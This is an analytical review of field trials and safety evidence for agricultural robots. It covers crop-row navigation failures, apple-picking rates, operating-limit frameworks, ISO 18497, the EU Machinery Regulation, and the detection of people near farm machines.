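*LeCropFollow* shows the physical failures only in a chart, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate of their share of collisions. LeCropFollow had 61 collisions in the 12 runs at the flowering stage. Even if all 29 perception failures happened in those runs, the other 32 collisions were physical failures, which is just over half. If the 29 also cover the 12 runs in harvested corn, where it collided about 58 more times, the physical share is about three-quarters. In either case, better perception would have prevented only a minority of the collisions.

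The ratio of 70 to 29 also depends on the mix of trials. More than half of the CropFollow++ runs were attempts to cross the gap, where it nearly always failed, so the difference would probably be smaller on a farm with few gaps. The categories also overlap somewhat, because a bad estimate of the row can cause violent steering, which the team counted as a physical failure of actuation.

### The same field after harvest

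The team ran LeCropFollow another 12 times after the harvest, among bare soil and leftover stalks. It averaged 4.8 collisions per run, compared with 5.1 in flowering corn. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.62), and the team concluded that the software had not come to depend on the field looking one particular way.

The reported averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval for the change, from 1.7 fewer collisions per run to 1.1 more. The trial therefore makes a doubling of collisions very unlikely, but it is compatible with a rise of about a fifth, so the non-significant result doesn't show that the two conditions are the same.

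Rough ground makes the comparison even less informative. If ruts and stalks caused most of the collisions, and the ruts were the same before and after harvest, the total would stay similar even if the robot had become noticeably better or worse at detecting the rows. It would help to break down the collisions by cause for each season, and to run CropFollow++ and CROW in the harvested rows. Without those runs, there is no way to tell whether LeCropFollow coped unusually well or the harvested field was no harder.

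The team tested the robot on the same plantation in both seasons, with the same row spacing they had built into the simulator. The trial can't show how the robot would do on a farm with wider rows or a steeper slope.

### A vineyard without leaves

Corn robots struggle with too many leaves, but a robot in an English vineyard had trouble because there were too few. In *Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing*, Sweeney, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot with wheels at Denbies Vineyard on 28 November 2025, when the vines had no leaves or grapes.

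The robot's software finds rows by repeatedly drawing a line through two random laser points and counting how many other points lie within 20 centimetres of it. It keeps the line with the most points nearby, removes those points and repeats the process to find up to eight lines. It then looks for a parallel pair that could be the edges of the robot's row, and refreshes its choice every 10 seconds.

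In its best run, the robot travelled 370 metres up and down one row in about 11 minutes without human help. It stayed an average of 14 centimetres from the centre of the row, but Sweeney and colleagues measured this from the robot's own estimate of the centre, which was sometimes wrong. Before this run, the team had also spent part of a two-hour session adjusting the software between attempts, so the run shows that the robot can complete a row but not how often it would.

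Where vegetation was missing, the vines beside the robot returned fewer laser points than those in the next row. The software sometimes selected the row with more points and acted as if the robot were in the neighbouring lane. It occasionally corrected itself when the plants reappeared, but in early attempts a person had to reset the robot's heading.

The team reduced the problem by hiding everything outside a narrow band around the robot. But at the end of a row, the robot needed to see sideways to find the next one. When the team removed the band, the robot's row estimate became unstable again, and it never changed rows reliably. A farmer with 60 rows would have to turn the robot by hand 59 times.

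### Picking apples

Harvesting robots can fail at picking individual fruit as well as at following a row. In *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*, Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026) tested a machine with two suction arms in two Washington State orchards in October 2025. The arms picked apples autonomously, but a person drove the tractor that pulled the machine, stopping at each tree and lining up the platform.

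The arms succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts to pick an apple, and attempts took about 7.5 seconds on average. Leaves hid some apples or blocked the suction cup. Branches pushed others out of reach or knocked them off the cup on the way back. The team evaluated 195 positions from about 250 trees and left out the rest because they were still calibrating or tuning the machine, so a grower might see a lower rate in the first few days.

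Zhu and colleagues describe 80% as a conservative lower limit on the share of apples harvested, because the arms can try again after a miss. That is reasonable for apples the robot has detected, but the figure excludes those it never detects, because it doesn't try to pick them. On the team's test photographs, taken in Michigan, the detector found 81% of the labelled apples after filtering, so the share of the whole crop that reaches the bin could be well below the success rate.

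The success rate also doesn't measure damage. After a month in cold storage, 12% to 19% of the robot-picked apples had punctures, compared with 6.5% of those picked by hand. About a third of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems. Some of the punctures probably came from the conveyor, since 10.4% of the hand-picked apples that went through it had punctures.

### Which failures gave a warning

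The robots in these trials could have detected some failures before any harm occurred, others only as they happened, and a few not at all:

| Failure | Sign available to the robot | When |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf in front of the corn robot's camera | Spread-out heatmap | Before a collision |
| Missing corn plants | Spread-out heatmap, or rows an implausible distance apart | Before a collision |
| Vineyard robot adopts the next row | Sudden sideways jump in the estimated row | Before it turns |
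| Rut or stalk hidden by leaves | Sudden tilt | Usually as the robot swerves |
| Apple falls off the suction cup | Change in air pressure | As it happens |
| Apple punctured during picking | None | Not at all |

A robot may fail to use a sign that is available to it. Sweeney and colleagues attribute both of the vineyard robot's problems to its lack of memory and of any confidence measure. Memory would probably have helped more. The wrong row had more laser points than the right one, so confidence based on the number of points would have been higher just when the robot was making its mistake. With a record of its last position, the robot could have ruled out having crossed a row of vines since then.

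Researchers have built warning systems for the type of robot used in the corn trials. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2022) describes software that uses the planned path, the camera image and the laser scan to estimate the probability of failure at each step ahead. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023), by Schreiber, Ji and colleagues, found that such systems can raise false alarms when a leaf briefly covers all the sensors. Their version reduced the false alarms by learning to recognise a blocked sensor and relying more on readings from a moment earlier. Relying on earlier readings works well for corn, which doesn't move, but would be riskier if a person had stepped into the row behind the leaf.

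Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At 20 images a second, a robot takes about 1,660 images while driving a 74.6-metre row at 0.9 m/s. If 1% of them triggered a false alarm, and each alarm were separate, there would be about 17 false alarms per row, compared with about five real collisions. Waiting for several consecutive suspicious images would remove many of the false alarms, but at that speed each extra half-second of waiting leaves 45 centimetres less for stopping.

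A distant farmer can't respond to a warning that arrives a second before a collision, so the robot needs a safe action it can take by itself. The apple picker has an easy one when its pressure sensors show that it has lost an apple: it closes the valve, moves the arm back and waits for a new image. If a joint stops reporting its position for half a second, the picker makes an emergency stop, and a person has to move the arms to a safe position before it can restart. LeCropFollow's planner, by contrast, can't choose to stop, so even with a perfect warning of a blocked row, it could only approach the obstacle more slowly.

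## Written operating limits and safety standards

If a robot collides five times per row in flowering corn, its maker can improve it or tell users in the manual not to use it there. Writing the limit costs much less, but the limit works only if the maker foresaw the condition and a person or sensor detects when the robot has entered it. Operating limits, safety standards and machinery laws are therefore useful evidence of how much engineers can specify in advance.

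### Describing where a farm machine may work

In November 2025, Felske and colleagues, from the harvester maker CLAAS and two German universities, published a method for writing a farm machine's operational design domain. The method borrows its structure from a standard for road vehicles and sorts the conditions into four categories. Three of these are *scenery*, which covers fixed things such as soil, slope and crop; *environment*, which covers weather, daylight, season, network signal and airborne dust; and *dynamic objects*, which are things that might move, including people, animals and other machines.

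The fourth category, *process*, is the farm work itself. Unlike a car, which leaves the road mostly unchanged, a combine harvester changes the field it works in, so each process entry has a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition. For example, a crop 70 centimetres tall becomes 20 centimetres tall when a cutter bar reaches it.

The first draft of the limits comes from what the machine has to do, what it is able to do, and an analysis of the hazards. The team then writes short scenarios to check the draft. To avoid forgetting anything, they build the scenarios from seven layers, six of which come from a German project on automated cars:

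| Layer | What it describes | Example from a wheat harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape and state of the field | Grain too damp to cut |
| 2 | Fixed surroundings | A road along the edge |
| 3 | Temporary changes | A fallen tree |
| 4 | Objects, people and animals | A pedestrian with a dog |
| 5 | Weather and light | An approaching thunderstorm |
| 6 | Digital information | A planned route |
| 7 | Farm process | Cutting the wheat |

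If a scenario contains something the limits forbid, the team changes either the scenario or the limits. If the limits allow conditions that no scenario covers, the team writes more scenarios or removes those conditions. They repeat this until nobody can think of a scenario that would change the limits.

That stopping rule has the same weakness as inverse reward design, which can't protect a robot from a disaster that nobody imagined. A team that imagined fewer disasters would finish sooner. The check also only compares one document with another, without testing any machines. Felske and colleagues leave that to a later stage, where they want engineers to test both within and beyond the limits.

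### Conditions that nobody listed

Every list of operating conditions needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. Suppose a weeder's limits mention sunshine and light rain but not hail. A *restrictive* rule excludes unlisted conditions, so the weeder must not work in hail, while a *permissive* rule includes them, so it may.

The restrictive rule is safer, but it can require an impractically long list. To let the machine work near other tractors, a purely restrictive list would have to specify every acceptable tractor. Felske and colleagues therefore combine the two rules. Anything not listed in the limits is excluded, but a listed item covers every variety of it unless a more detailed entry narrows it down. For example, "tractors" allows all tractors, while "green tractors under 200 kilowatts" allows far fewer.

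Under this combination, a lot depends on how people categorize conditions. The limits in the wheat example rule out dense fog, heavy rain and dense dust, but they don't mention smoke from a burning field nearby. Two careful engineers could read the same table and disagree about whether smoke counts as weather. If it does, the harvester may work in it, because the weather entry starts from "all weather conditions"; otherwise, the harvester has to stop.

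### The wheat harvest

In the first draft of the wheat example, trained staff harvest the headland, which leaves a clear boundary around the field. An autonomous combine then cuts the rest, day and night, and stops only for heavy rain or dense fog. Machines with drivers may carry grain away or sow the next crop in the same field. People may be in the field only if they are inside a machine.

Six scenarios revealed gaps in this draft. In one, a pedestrian and a dog cross the far side of the field while a tractor cultivates the stubble and a low sun shines through the trees. In another, a person's upper body appears behind the harvested headland of a steep field. In a third, an oncoming tractor trails a dense cloud of dust.

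The first draft of the limits banned people from the field. Felske and colleagues dropped the ban because they concluded that nobody can effectively keep people out of a field under normal conditions. They added people to the limits instead, both with and without objects such as umbrellas. This is the most valuable change in the example because the harvester must now be able to cope with pedestrians, so safety no longer depends on them staying away.

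The revised table has entries for fog, rain, dust and humidity, but still none for glare from a low sun. Because the framework treats sunlight as part of the weather, the harvester apparently has to work safely while facing a low sun, although nobody wrote that requirement down. The table also has no entry for a half-hidden person, since it classifies people by whether they are carrying something but not by how much of them is visible. An engineer who planned tests from the table could test a person with an umbrella and never test one who is visible only from the waist up.

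The dust led to a new limit, which bars the harvester from working in dust when visibility is 50 metres or less. For fog and rain, the limit is 25 metres. Felske and colleagues give no reason for the difference, which would cause trouble in practice. At a visibility of 40 metres, the harvester would have to tell dust from fog, because it should stop in dust but carry on in fog.

They also set a minimum distance between the harvester and other machines, so that nobody has to predict the other machines' paths. Two machines approaching each other, each travelling at 20 km/h, close a gap of 50 metres in 4.5 seconds. That speed is about as fast as farm machinery usually goes. The table gives the minimum distance only as a letter, D, and also uses letters for the maximum slope, humidity and grain moisture. This is reasonable in a simplified example meant to demonstrate a method, but choosing the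 values is much harder than listing the quantities. The value of D depends on braking distance, sensor range and the behaviour of the harvester's driver and any driver of the other machine.

The harvest also changes the conditions that the limits describe. The harvester is allowed to cut wheat 40 to 60 centimetres tall, and it leaves stubble of 5 to 25 centimetres. Each pass removes cover that could hide a crouching child, but it also raises dust, as does the tractor that cultivates the stubble afterwards. A harvester could therefore start a pass within its visibility limit and finish outside it with no change in the weather. A storm could also flatten part of the crop to below 40 centimetres overnight, which would put that part of the field out of bounds.

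### Limits that a machine can check

Someone or something has to check these limits while the harvester works. The answers in this table assume common sensors and are not part of the framework:

| Limit | Could the harvester check it? |
|---|---|
| The field is in Portugal | Yes, by satellite positioning |
| The slope is below the maximum | Yes, with a tilt sensor, but only for the ground it is already on |
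| The grain is dry enough | Yes, once it has cut some |
| Other machines are at least D away | Yes if they transmit their positions, otherwise only if it detects them |
| Visibility in dust is above 50 metres | Roughly, if it has a landmark at a known distance |
| The crop is winter wheat | Not easily, but the farmer knows what she sowed |
| Trained staff cut the headland | It could detect the cut strip, but not the training |

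A machine can most reliably check limits on its own position, tilt and load. It is poor at checking limits on what it can see, which matter most to pedestrians, because dust that hides a person may also hide the evidence that anything is missing.

Felske and colleagues give a second example, about an autonomous tractor that cultivates stubble. In one scenario, a very tall person is at the edge of the field. The team imagines that the tractor's software might mistake anyone 2 metres or taller for a tree, so they exclude people of that height from the operating limits. The tractor could never check this limit, because it would have to recognise the tall person as a person.

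The tractor is hypothetical, and finding such a flaw on paper is useful. But the sensible response is to improve the detector or fence the field. Changing the operating limits to exclude tall people makes them consistent with the software but leaves a tall walker in the same danger as before.

### The four parts of ISO 18497

ISO 18497, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main safety standard for autonomous farm machines. In July 2024, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) replaced the single 2018 document with four parts. These parts set out general principles because ISO considers farm machines too varied for one set of detailed requirements. Committees can write stricter or more specific standards for particular machines, and those take precedence.

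Part 1 covers vocabulary and the design of the machine as a whole, including start-up, alarms, monitoring and faults. ISO applies the word "autonomous" to a machine's functions rather than to the machine as a whole. A tractor might steer autonomously while a person controls the height of the hoe. ISO also avoids the six levels of automation used for cars. Setting up or programming a machine doesn't count as operating it, so a robot can be in autonomous mode even if a farmer spent the morning configuring it.

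Part 2 deals with people and obstacles. ISO acknowledges that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and lists 18 typical reasons why a machine detects a person late or not at all. These include crops, dust and direct sunlight, as in the wheat harvest. On uneven ground, a laser scanner may point at the soil or the sky as the vehicle pitches. A thermal sensor can miss a person who is the same temperature as the surroundings, as can happen on a hot August afternoon. Other causes lie inside the machine, such as a processor busy with another task.

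The same part requires makers to provide for the "prevention" of missed, late and mistaken detections. If no sensor is perfect, this can only mean making such failures rare enough, and the clause sets no figure for how rare. An annex on detection performance is informative, so makers don't have to follow it.

Part 3 covers keeping a machine inside its operating zone. The Danish edition, Danish Standards' *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), states that choosing the zone is outside the standard's scope. If a public footpath crosses a wheat field, the standard can help a maker stop the harvester from leaving the field, but it doesn't specify whether the zone should include the footpath.

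Part 4 lists five methods for verifying these requirements: inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis. It sets a minimum for each requirement, and for preventing missed detections the minimum is two of the five methods. It also gives about 25 pages of example test procedures, but these too are informative, meaning not mandatory. A maker therefore has to verify the machine but has considerable freedom in choosing how hard the tests are. The final validation includes a review of whether the tests were appropriate, which helps if the reviewer is willing to reject inadequate ones.

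The maker's own risk assessment has even more influence, because the principles apply only to hazards that the maker judges significant. The standard is mainly concerned with injury to operators and bystanders, so a hoeing robot that destroyed every lettuce in a field could still comply. The standard does not cover forestry, public roads, machines made before its publication, or "systems applied to agricultural machinery and tractors put into use before" that date. On one reading, this wording excludes a driverless kit fitted in 2026 to a tractor bought in 2015, although such retrofits are among the most common ways to make a tractor driverless.

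### Writing a test for sensors that detect people

Machinery makers have asked for something more specific. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) describes a workshop held in early 2024 by the German machinery association VDMA and an industry foundation for farm electronics. Participants found the specifications in ISO 18497 insufficient for bringing autonomous farm machines safely to market. The workshop took place some months before ISO published the standard's four new parts, so the criticism applies to the old standard, or perhaps to a draft, rather than to the current text.

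VDMA then set up a working group on sensor tests, focused on detecting people. Its members include machine makers, sensor suppliers, universities and testing specialists, and it wants its guidelines to become at least an ISO technical specification. The group intends to test each sensor together with its software and safety functions. This is sensible because the software can mistake a person for a tree even when the camera is good.

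The group looks for gaps in existing sensor standards, such as the indoor, industrial focus of one widely used standard. It also tries to reduce crop type, soil condition and field shape to a short list of features that affect detection. Happich and colleagues admit that this gets harder as conditions get closer to those of a real field.

One proposal is to borrow methods from electronics to keep the number of tests manageable. If six conditions, including dust, the angle of the sun and how much of a person is visible, each have three levels, testing every combination would take 729 tests. An *orthogonal array* uses only 18, chosen so that for any two conditions, every pair of levels occurs equally often.

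Six conditions with three levels each have 540 three-way combinations, and 18 tests can include at most 360 of them, so at least a third would go untested. The untested combinations might include thick dust, a low sun and a half-hidden person together. Engineers could add tests for the combinations that worry them most, but that again requires someone to think of them.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation adds

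Manufacturers may ignore an ISO standard unless a law or a customer requires it, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will be binding from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The EU corrected the original date of 14 January 2027, as a timetable from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows, and a 2026 paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly also gives the later date. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint letter published by CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, manufacturers asked to delay only the cybersecurity rules.

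CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* explains that the old directive assumes a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement, while the new regulation allows a remote supervisor instead. The supervisor may give only a few specified orders and must be able to see the working area before giving them. These limits matter most when a machine has stopped by itself.

Suppose the wheat harvester stops in the tractor's dust cloud and alerts a supervisor 3 kilometres away. If she is watching through the harvester's camera, the dust blocks her view too, so she is not allowed to restart the machine until the air clears. If the harvester has instead stopped in front of a fallen tree, she can see the problem but is not allowed to steer around it from her desk. In both cases the rule prevents a hasty restart, as intended, but it also requires someone to be close enough to drive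 over, which matters to a farmer who hoped to leave the harvester alone all night.

These rules don't cover every driverless machine. The regulation excludes farm tractors covered by a separate EU regulation, and the parts and equipment designed for them, but it includes machinery mounted on those tractors. The electric weeding rover in the Georgia cotton field would be subject to the supervisory rules if someone sold it in Europe. An ordinary tractor with a driverless kit appears to be exempt, even though it is much heavier, but the hoe mounted on the back is not. ISO 18497 covers tractors as well as other farm machines, so it could fill part of this gap, at least for new tractors.

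A standard can also help a maker comply with the law. Once the EU cites a European standard in its official journal, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But the Danish edition of Part 3 matches its clauses to the 2006 directive, which the new regulation repeals, so makers will need the clauses matched to the new regulation. The Danish edition also marks starting and stopping as "not covered", which is reasonable for a document about boundaries.

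Cameras that recognise people could have fallen under both the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, uses such a camera as an example of the overlap. An amending regulation in 2026 moved machinery to what *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as a sectoral approach, in which the machinery rules incorporate requirements from the AI Act. Makers of farm robots should therefore find most of their obligations in the machinery rules.

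### Responsibility inside and outside the limits

A written limit gives testers a specific claim to check. A single failure on a slope of 10% or less disproves "works on slopes of up to 10%", whereas "works on most fields" is almost impossible to disprove. Testers can also try the machine on an 11% slope to see whether it stops or tips over.

Written limits also make it clearer who is responsible. The road-vehicle standard on which Felske and colleagues based their framework requires manufacturers to supply an operational design domain and makes the machine's operators responsible for staying inside it. If a harvester with a 50-metre minimum visibility limit hit someone in dust when visibility was 30 metres, an investigator could ask who was supposed to enforce the limit. If the maker had promised that the harvester would stop by itself, the maker would have to explain why it didn't. Without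 a written limit, the maker and the operators could both argue that conditions were normal. Even with one, liability is harder to assign when the tractor and implement come from different makers, and Happich and colleagues list how to divide it between them as an open question.

This division of responsibility also gives makers a reason to write narrow limits, because each exclusion transfers some risk to the farmer, who is often badly placed to carry it. If rain is forecast for the morning, a farmer judging at 2 a.m. whether she can see 50 metres through dust has a strong financial reason to decide that she can. A limit that the harvester measures and enforces itself doesn't depend on her judgement or finances. Where the machine can't measure a condition, the maker could choose a cruder limit that it can measure, such as daylight hours only. That would waste some good harvesting time, but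 the farmer would know when to stop and the machine could stop itself.

Conditions that these documents don't list remain a problem for everyone, and they are the strongest reason not to treat compliance as proof of safety. The documents all record what makers intend or must do. A harvester could satisfy every clause and still miss a person in the stubble, and only measurements of its sensors can show how often that would happen. The regulation does provide for some evidence from accidents, because EU countries must report data on accidents and serious "close calls" for the categories of machinery that the law singles out for special checks, and for others that concern them. The first reports were due by 20 July 2025, a year and a half before the regulation applies. Reports are then due every five years, so those in 2030 will be the first that could include accidents under the new rules.

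## Sensor tests and risk models for people near machines

A machine heading towards someone has to detect the person, react and stop before it reaches them. Engineers can measure or calculate each step, so the numbers are more precise than most evidence on farm robots. They can still be misleading, because a short stopping distance doesn't help if a branch hides the person until the machine is too close to stop.

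### From detection to standstill

The distance a machine needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the machine's speed, t is the delay between the person coming into view and the brakes acting, and a is the rate at which it slows down. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance.

In *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers*, Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026) calculated these distances for Grillon, a two-tonne weeding rover from the French firm Cyclair. With the slower of two obstacle detectors, the wheels receive the command to brake after a delay of 341 milliseconds. Analysing the image takes only 64 milliseconds, while capturing it takes 100 and transferring the data takes 70. At its top speed of 1.2 m/s, the rover travels 0.41 metres during the delay and another 0.22 metres while braking, a total of 0.63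 metres. The faster detector analyses an image in 14 milliseconds, but this only reduces the total to 0.57 metres.

That is enough for someone standing still. But the rover takes about 0.7 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers a metre, so it has to detect her from at least 1.6 metres away. A machine travelling at 20 km/h with the same delay and brakes would have to detect even a stationary person from at least 6.6 metres away, or 11.4 metres if it slowed down half as quickly, perhaps because the soil was wet.

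The sensor's range has to exceed the stopping distance. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, describes a large orchard robot that stops within 1.4 metres from a speed of 1.4 m/s. One of its safety systems uses a laser scanner to detect the reflective strips on high-visibility vests. The beams spread out with distance, so beyond a certain range a strip can fall between two of them. Bell estimated that range as

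r = w / (2 tan(α/2))

where w is the width of the strip and α is the angle between neighbouring beams. With strips 5 centimetres wide and beams 0.8 degrees apart, r is about 3.6 metres. In tests on 863 views of people in vests, the system found everyone up to 4 metres away and missed more people at longer distances. It also produced no false alarms in over 20,000 scans of an orchard. This is an excellent result for a robot that stops in 1.4 metres. On the 20 km/h machine, the same scanner might not detect the vest until it was too late to stop.

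These calculations assume that the person is within a sensor's field of view. Bell describes an earlier driverless tractor with blind spots below its forward sensors, at its sides and behind it. Grillon's laser scanner is 80 centimetres above the ground and doesn't detect anything shorter. The scanner may not trigger the brakes if someone has fallen in front of the rover.

### People behind trees, posts and bins

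People in orchards often work with their upper bodies among the branches. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) tested how well cameras detect them, using a tractor in a Florida orange grove and a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. The team labelled more than 76,000 images of people standing, crouching, walking and climbing ladders, and used a mannequin for falls.

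They scored each detector by its average detection rate. This is the share of people it finds, averaged over several levels of sensitivity and several requirements for how closely its box must fit the person. The sensitivity settings ranged from roughly one false alarm a second to one every two minutes. The best detector had these rates:

| Person | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| More than 70% visible | 67.3% |
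| 30% to 70% visible | 47.2% |
| Less than 30% visible | 16.8% |
| Falling, lying down or on a ladder | 41.1% |

A robot would probably outperform these figures. It gets many images of each person, and it can stop for someone without drawing an accurate box around them. Detectors have also improved since 2017. But better software can't recover the parts of a person hidden behind a branch, and the team found that even people often struggled to identify the most heavily hidden workers from a single image.

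The best detector scored 70.4% on moving people and 56.4% on still ones, partly because the moving people were less often hidden. When trained only on orange orchards, the detector scored 43.4% in apple orchards, compared with 65.8% when trained on both. Adding photographs of city streets to the training data didn't help.

Bell lists posts and bins among the objects that can partly hide someone from a laser scanner as they step into a vehicle's path. A post can also cause errors when it hides nothing, because one of Bell's methods treated neighbouring laser points at similar distances as a single object and could merge a person with the trunk or post beside them. Separating them is harder at a distance, since only about five of the scanner's 16 layers of beams would fall on a person 1.7 metres tall standing 10 metres away. At that range, the person labelling the data could hardly recognise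 anyone from a single scan.

A detector that did well on test images could still fail in the orchard, so makers could not rely on the test score alone. Bell trained a network to sort images by whether they showed a person in the robot's path, a person elsewhere or nobody. It classified 99.4% of the test images correctly, but in field testing it recognised people outside the path in only 2 of 300 images. Bell suspected that these people looked too small, or that the training images didn't cover the conditions in the field.

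### Obstacles under the canopy

Cyclair places Grillon's scanner above the crop because the leaves would otherwise trigger it. The 2026 study tested whether a camera could detect obstacles below the scanner. The researchers couldn't photograph every object that might turn up in a field, so they trained a network on 5,400 images of rapeseed, all without obstacles. The network learns to reconstruct the main features of a normal scene from the current image and its memory of the previous two. It reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so a large error anywhere in the image suggests an obstacle.

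Biardeau and colleagues measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with an obstacle gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They tested a heavier and a lighter version:

| Version | Analysis time | AUROC in rapeseed | AUROC in corn |
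|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier | 64 ms | 0.973 | 0.880 |
| Lighter | 14 ms | 0.950 | 0.823 |

The headline figures of 0.973 and 14 milliseconds therefore come from different versions. PatchCore, a method known for finding defects in factory products, did slightly better in rapeseed, at 0.977, and much better in corn, at 0.917.

The share of obstacles the rover detects depends on the threshold, the error score above which it stops, so an AUROC of 0.950 doesn't mean that it detects 95% of them. If the scores of clear and blocked images follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of clear images, the lighter version would detect about half of the blocked images in rapeseed and 16% in corn.

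The study lists tarpaulins, plastic debris, pieces of wood, fence posts and irrigation hoses among its test obstacles, but no animals. People appeared only occasionally, and the study doesn't report a separate detection rate for them, so it can't show how often the rover would miss a person lying in the crop. All the fields were around one French village. Small shadows in the corn also produced high error scores, perhaps because the rapeseed images contained none like them. A useful next test would be to place mannequins under the leaves of several crops and record how far the rover was from each one when it stopped.

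### A risk model of an ultraviolet robot

Researchers can use models to estimate how often a dangerous robot would hurt people, since they can't expose people to it thousands of times to find out. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, modelled the risk from a robot that uses ultraviolet-C light against powdery mildew, a fungal disease of strawberries. The robot treats the plants at night, about once a week, and its light can harm people's eyes. An earlier analysis had found that the riskiest situation was someone approaching from the side while the robot moved from one row to the next.

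The team divided the area around the robot into three zones. The green zone is more than 7 metres away, where the light can't hurt people. The yellow zone is between 3 and 7 metres away, and the red zone, where harm may occur, is closer than 3 metres.

The model combines the states of a person, a robot and a sensor. The person is out of range or in one of the zones. The robot is treating a row, moving between rows or paused. The sensor reports nobody, someone in the green zone or someone in the yellow zone. At each time step, each may change state with a given probability, and a report of a person pauses the robot. Software then calculates the probability that someone will be in the red zone while the robot is moving between rows.

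The team assumed these detection rates:

| Detector | Green zone | Yellow zone | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0% | 0% | None |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | About tenfold |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About a hundredfold |

They also varied how people behave. A person determined to reach the robot always moves closer. An aware person moves into the green and yellow zones with probability 0.5 each and into the red zone with probability 0.3. Awareness reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level without a good detector.

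That is a sensible warning against relying on signs and training alone, but it depends heavily on the 0.3 figure. Someone who steps into a harmful zone on three out of ten occasions isn't very careful, so the model probably understates what thorough training could achieve. It also doesn't test a locked gate.

The definition of injury is also strict. Any entry into the red zone counts as an injury, whether a worker crosses its edge for a second or stands beside the lamp, although the harm from ultraviolet light depends on distance and exposure time.

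A detector can greatly reduce the risk of injury and still leave it too high. Adam and colleagues put the probability of injury in an encounter above 0.1 without a detector and above 0.01 with a normal one. At 0.01, a farm with 20 such encounters a season would expect an injury about once every five seasons. The model doesn't estimate how many encounters a farm would have, so someone would need to count them before using the model to decide whether the robot is safe enough.

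### When one leaf defeats every check

The model draws a new random result each time the sensor checks for a person, which can overstate the benefit of extra checks. If each check independently misses a person 30% of the time, all three miss her only 2.7% of the time. But if the misses happen because a leaf blocks the sensor's view during all three checks, the rate stays at 30%.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a leaf hides the person completely in 10% of encounters, and the remaining misses are independent. If each check misses 30% of people overall, it must miss about 22% of those who aren't behind the leaf. Three checks together then miss about 11% of people, four times the figure for fully independent checks. Adding more checks could not bring this below 10%.

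Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several protections at once. Bell proposed reducing such failures by combining laser scanners and cameras with different software and processors. The systems could also check each other. For example, if another sensor detects a person within 4 metres but the vest detector finds no vest, the robot should stop, because the person may not be wearing one.

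Adding a second sensor protects well against a software fault or a dirty lens, but less well against leaves that block the view. A camera and a laser scanner at the front of a tractor view the person from almost the same place, so one branch can block both. A second camera on the other side of the row would help more than a second brand of camera on the bonnet. Radar might also help, since it can detect some objects through vegetation.

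### What a safety rating covers

Adam and colleagues translated their results into *safety integrity levels*, which grade a safety function from 1 to 4 by how much it reduces risk. They equated the tenfold reduction with level 1 and the hundredfold reduction with level 2. These factors apply to functions needed at most about once a year. For functions needed more often, the underlying standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. A robot that works every week on a farm with workers and visitors could easily need its safety function more than once a year.

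The standard also covers hardware quality and how engineers develop the software. Assuming a detection rate of 99% can help a maker decide to aim for level 2, but it doesn't show that a real detector has reached that level. The model is more useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them, which is its intended purpose.

Machinery makers often use a related scale of performance levels, from a to e, with e the most demanding. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what determines the level, including how much backup the system has, how long its parts last before failing dangerously, and what share of dangerous failures it detects. Bell's risk assessment called for level d during research trials and level e for commercial use, mainly because untrained people in a working orchard might not know how to avoid the robot.

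Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence by driving alone, a maker would need about 3 million hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand robots three years at a thousand hours each per year. Makers therefore have to rely mostly on analysing the parts and the design. This analysis works for a relay with a known failure rate, but a camera in perfect working order can still miss a picker behind a branch. ISO 18497 sets no figure for missed detections, so a good rating for the electronics may provide little information about the risk to that picker.

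### Two robots and six strawberry pickers

In trials on working farms, researchers can observe how people behave around robots instead of relying on the assumptions in risk models. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (Peng, 2021) describes two robots that carried trays for six professional strawberry pickers near Lompoc, California, in November 2020. Pickers normally walk each full tray to the edge of the field themselves. In the trial, carts weighed the fruit while software predicted when each tray would be full. When a tray was nearly full, the picker pressed a button to request a robot, and a light showed whether one was coming.

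Efficiency, the share of time spent picking, rose by about 12% on the first day and 8.8% on the second. Peng couldn't have the crew pick the same strawberries twice, so these figures compare the trial with an estimate of how long the pickers would have spent carrying the trays themselves. That estimate used walking speeds from only five or six trips per picker. It is still believable that efficiency rose, since the robots replaced long walks with short ones.

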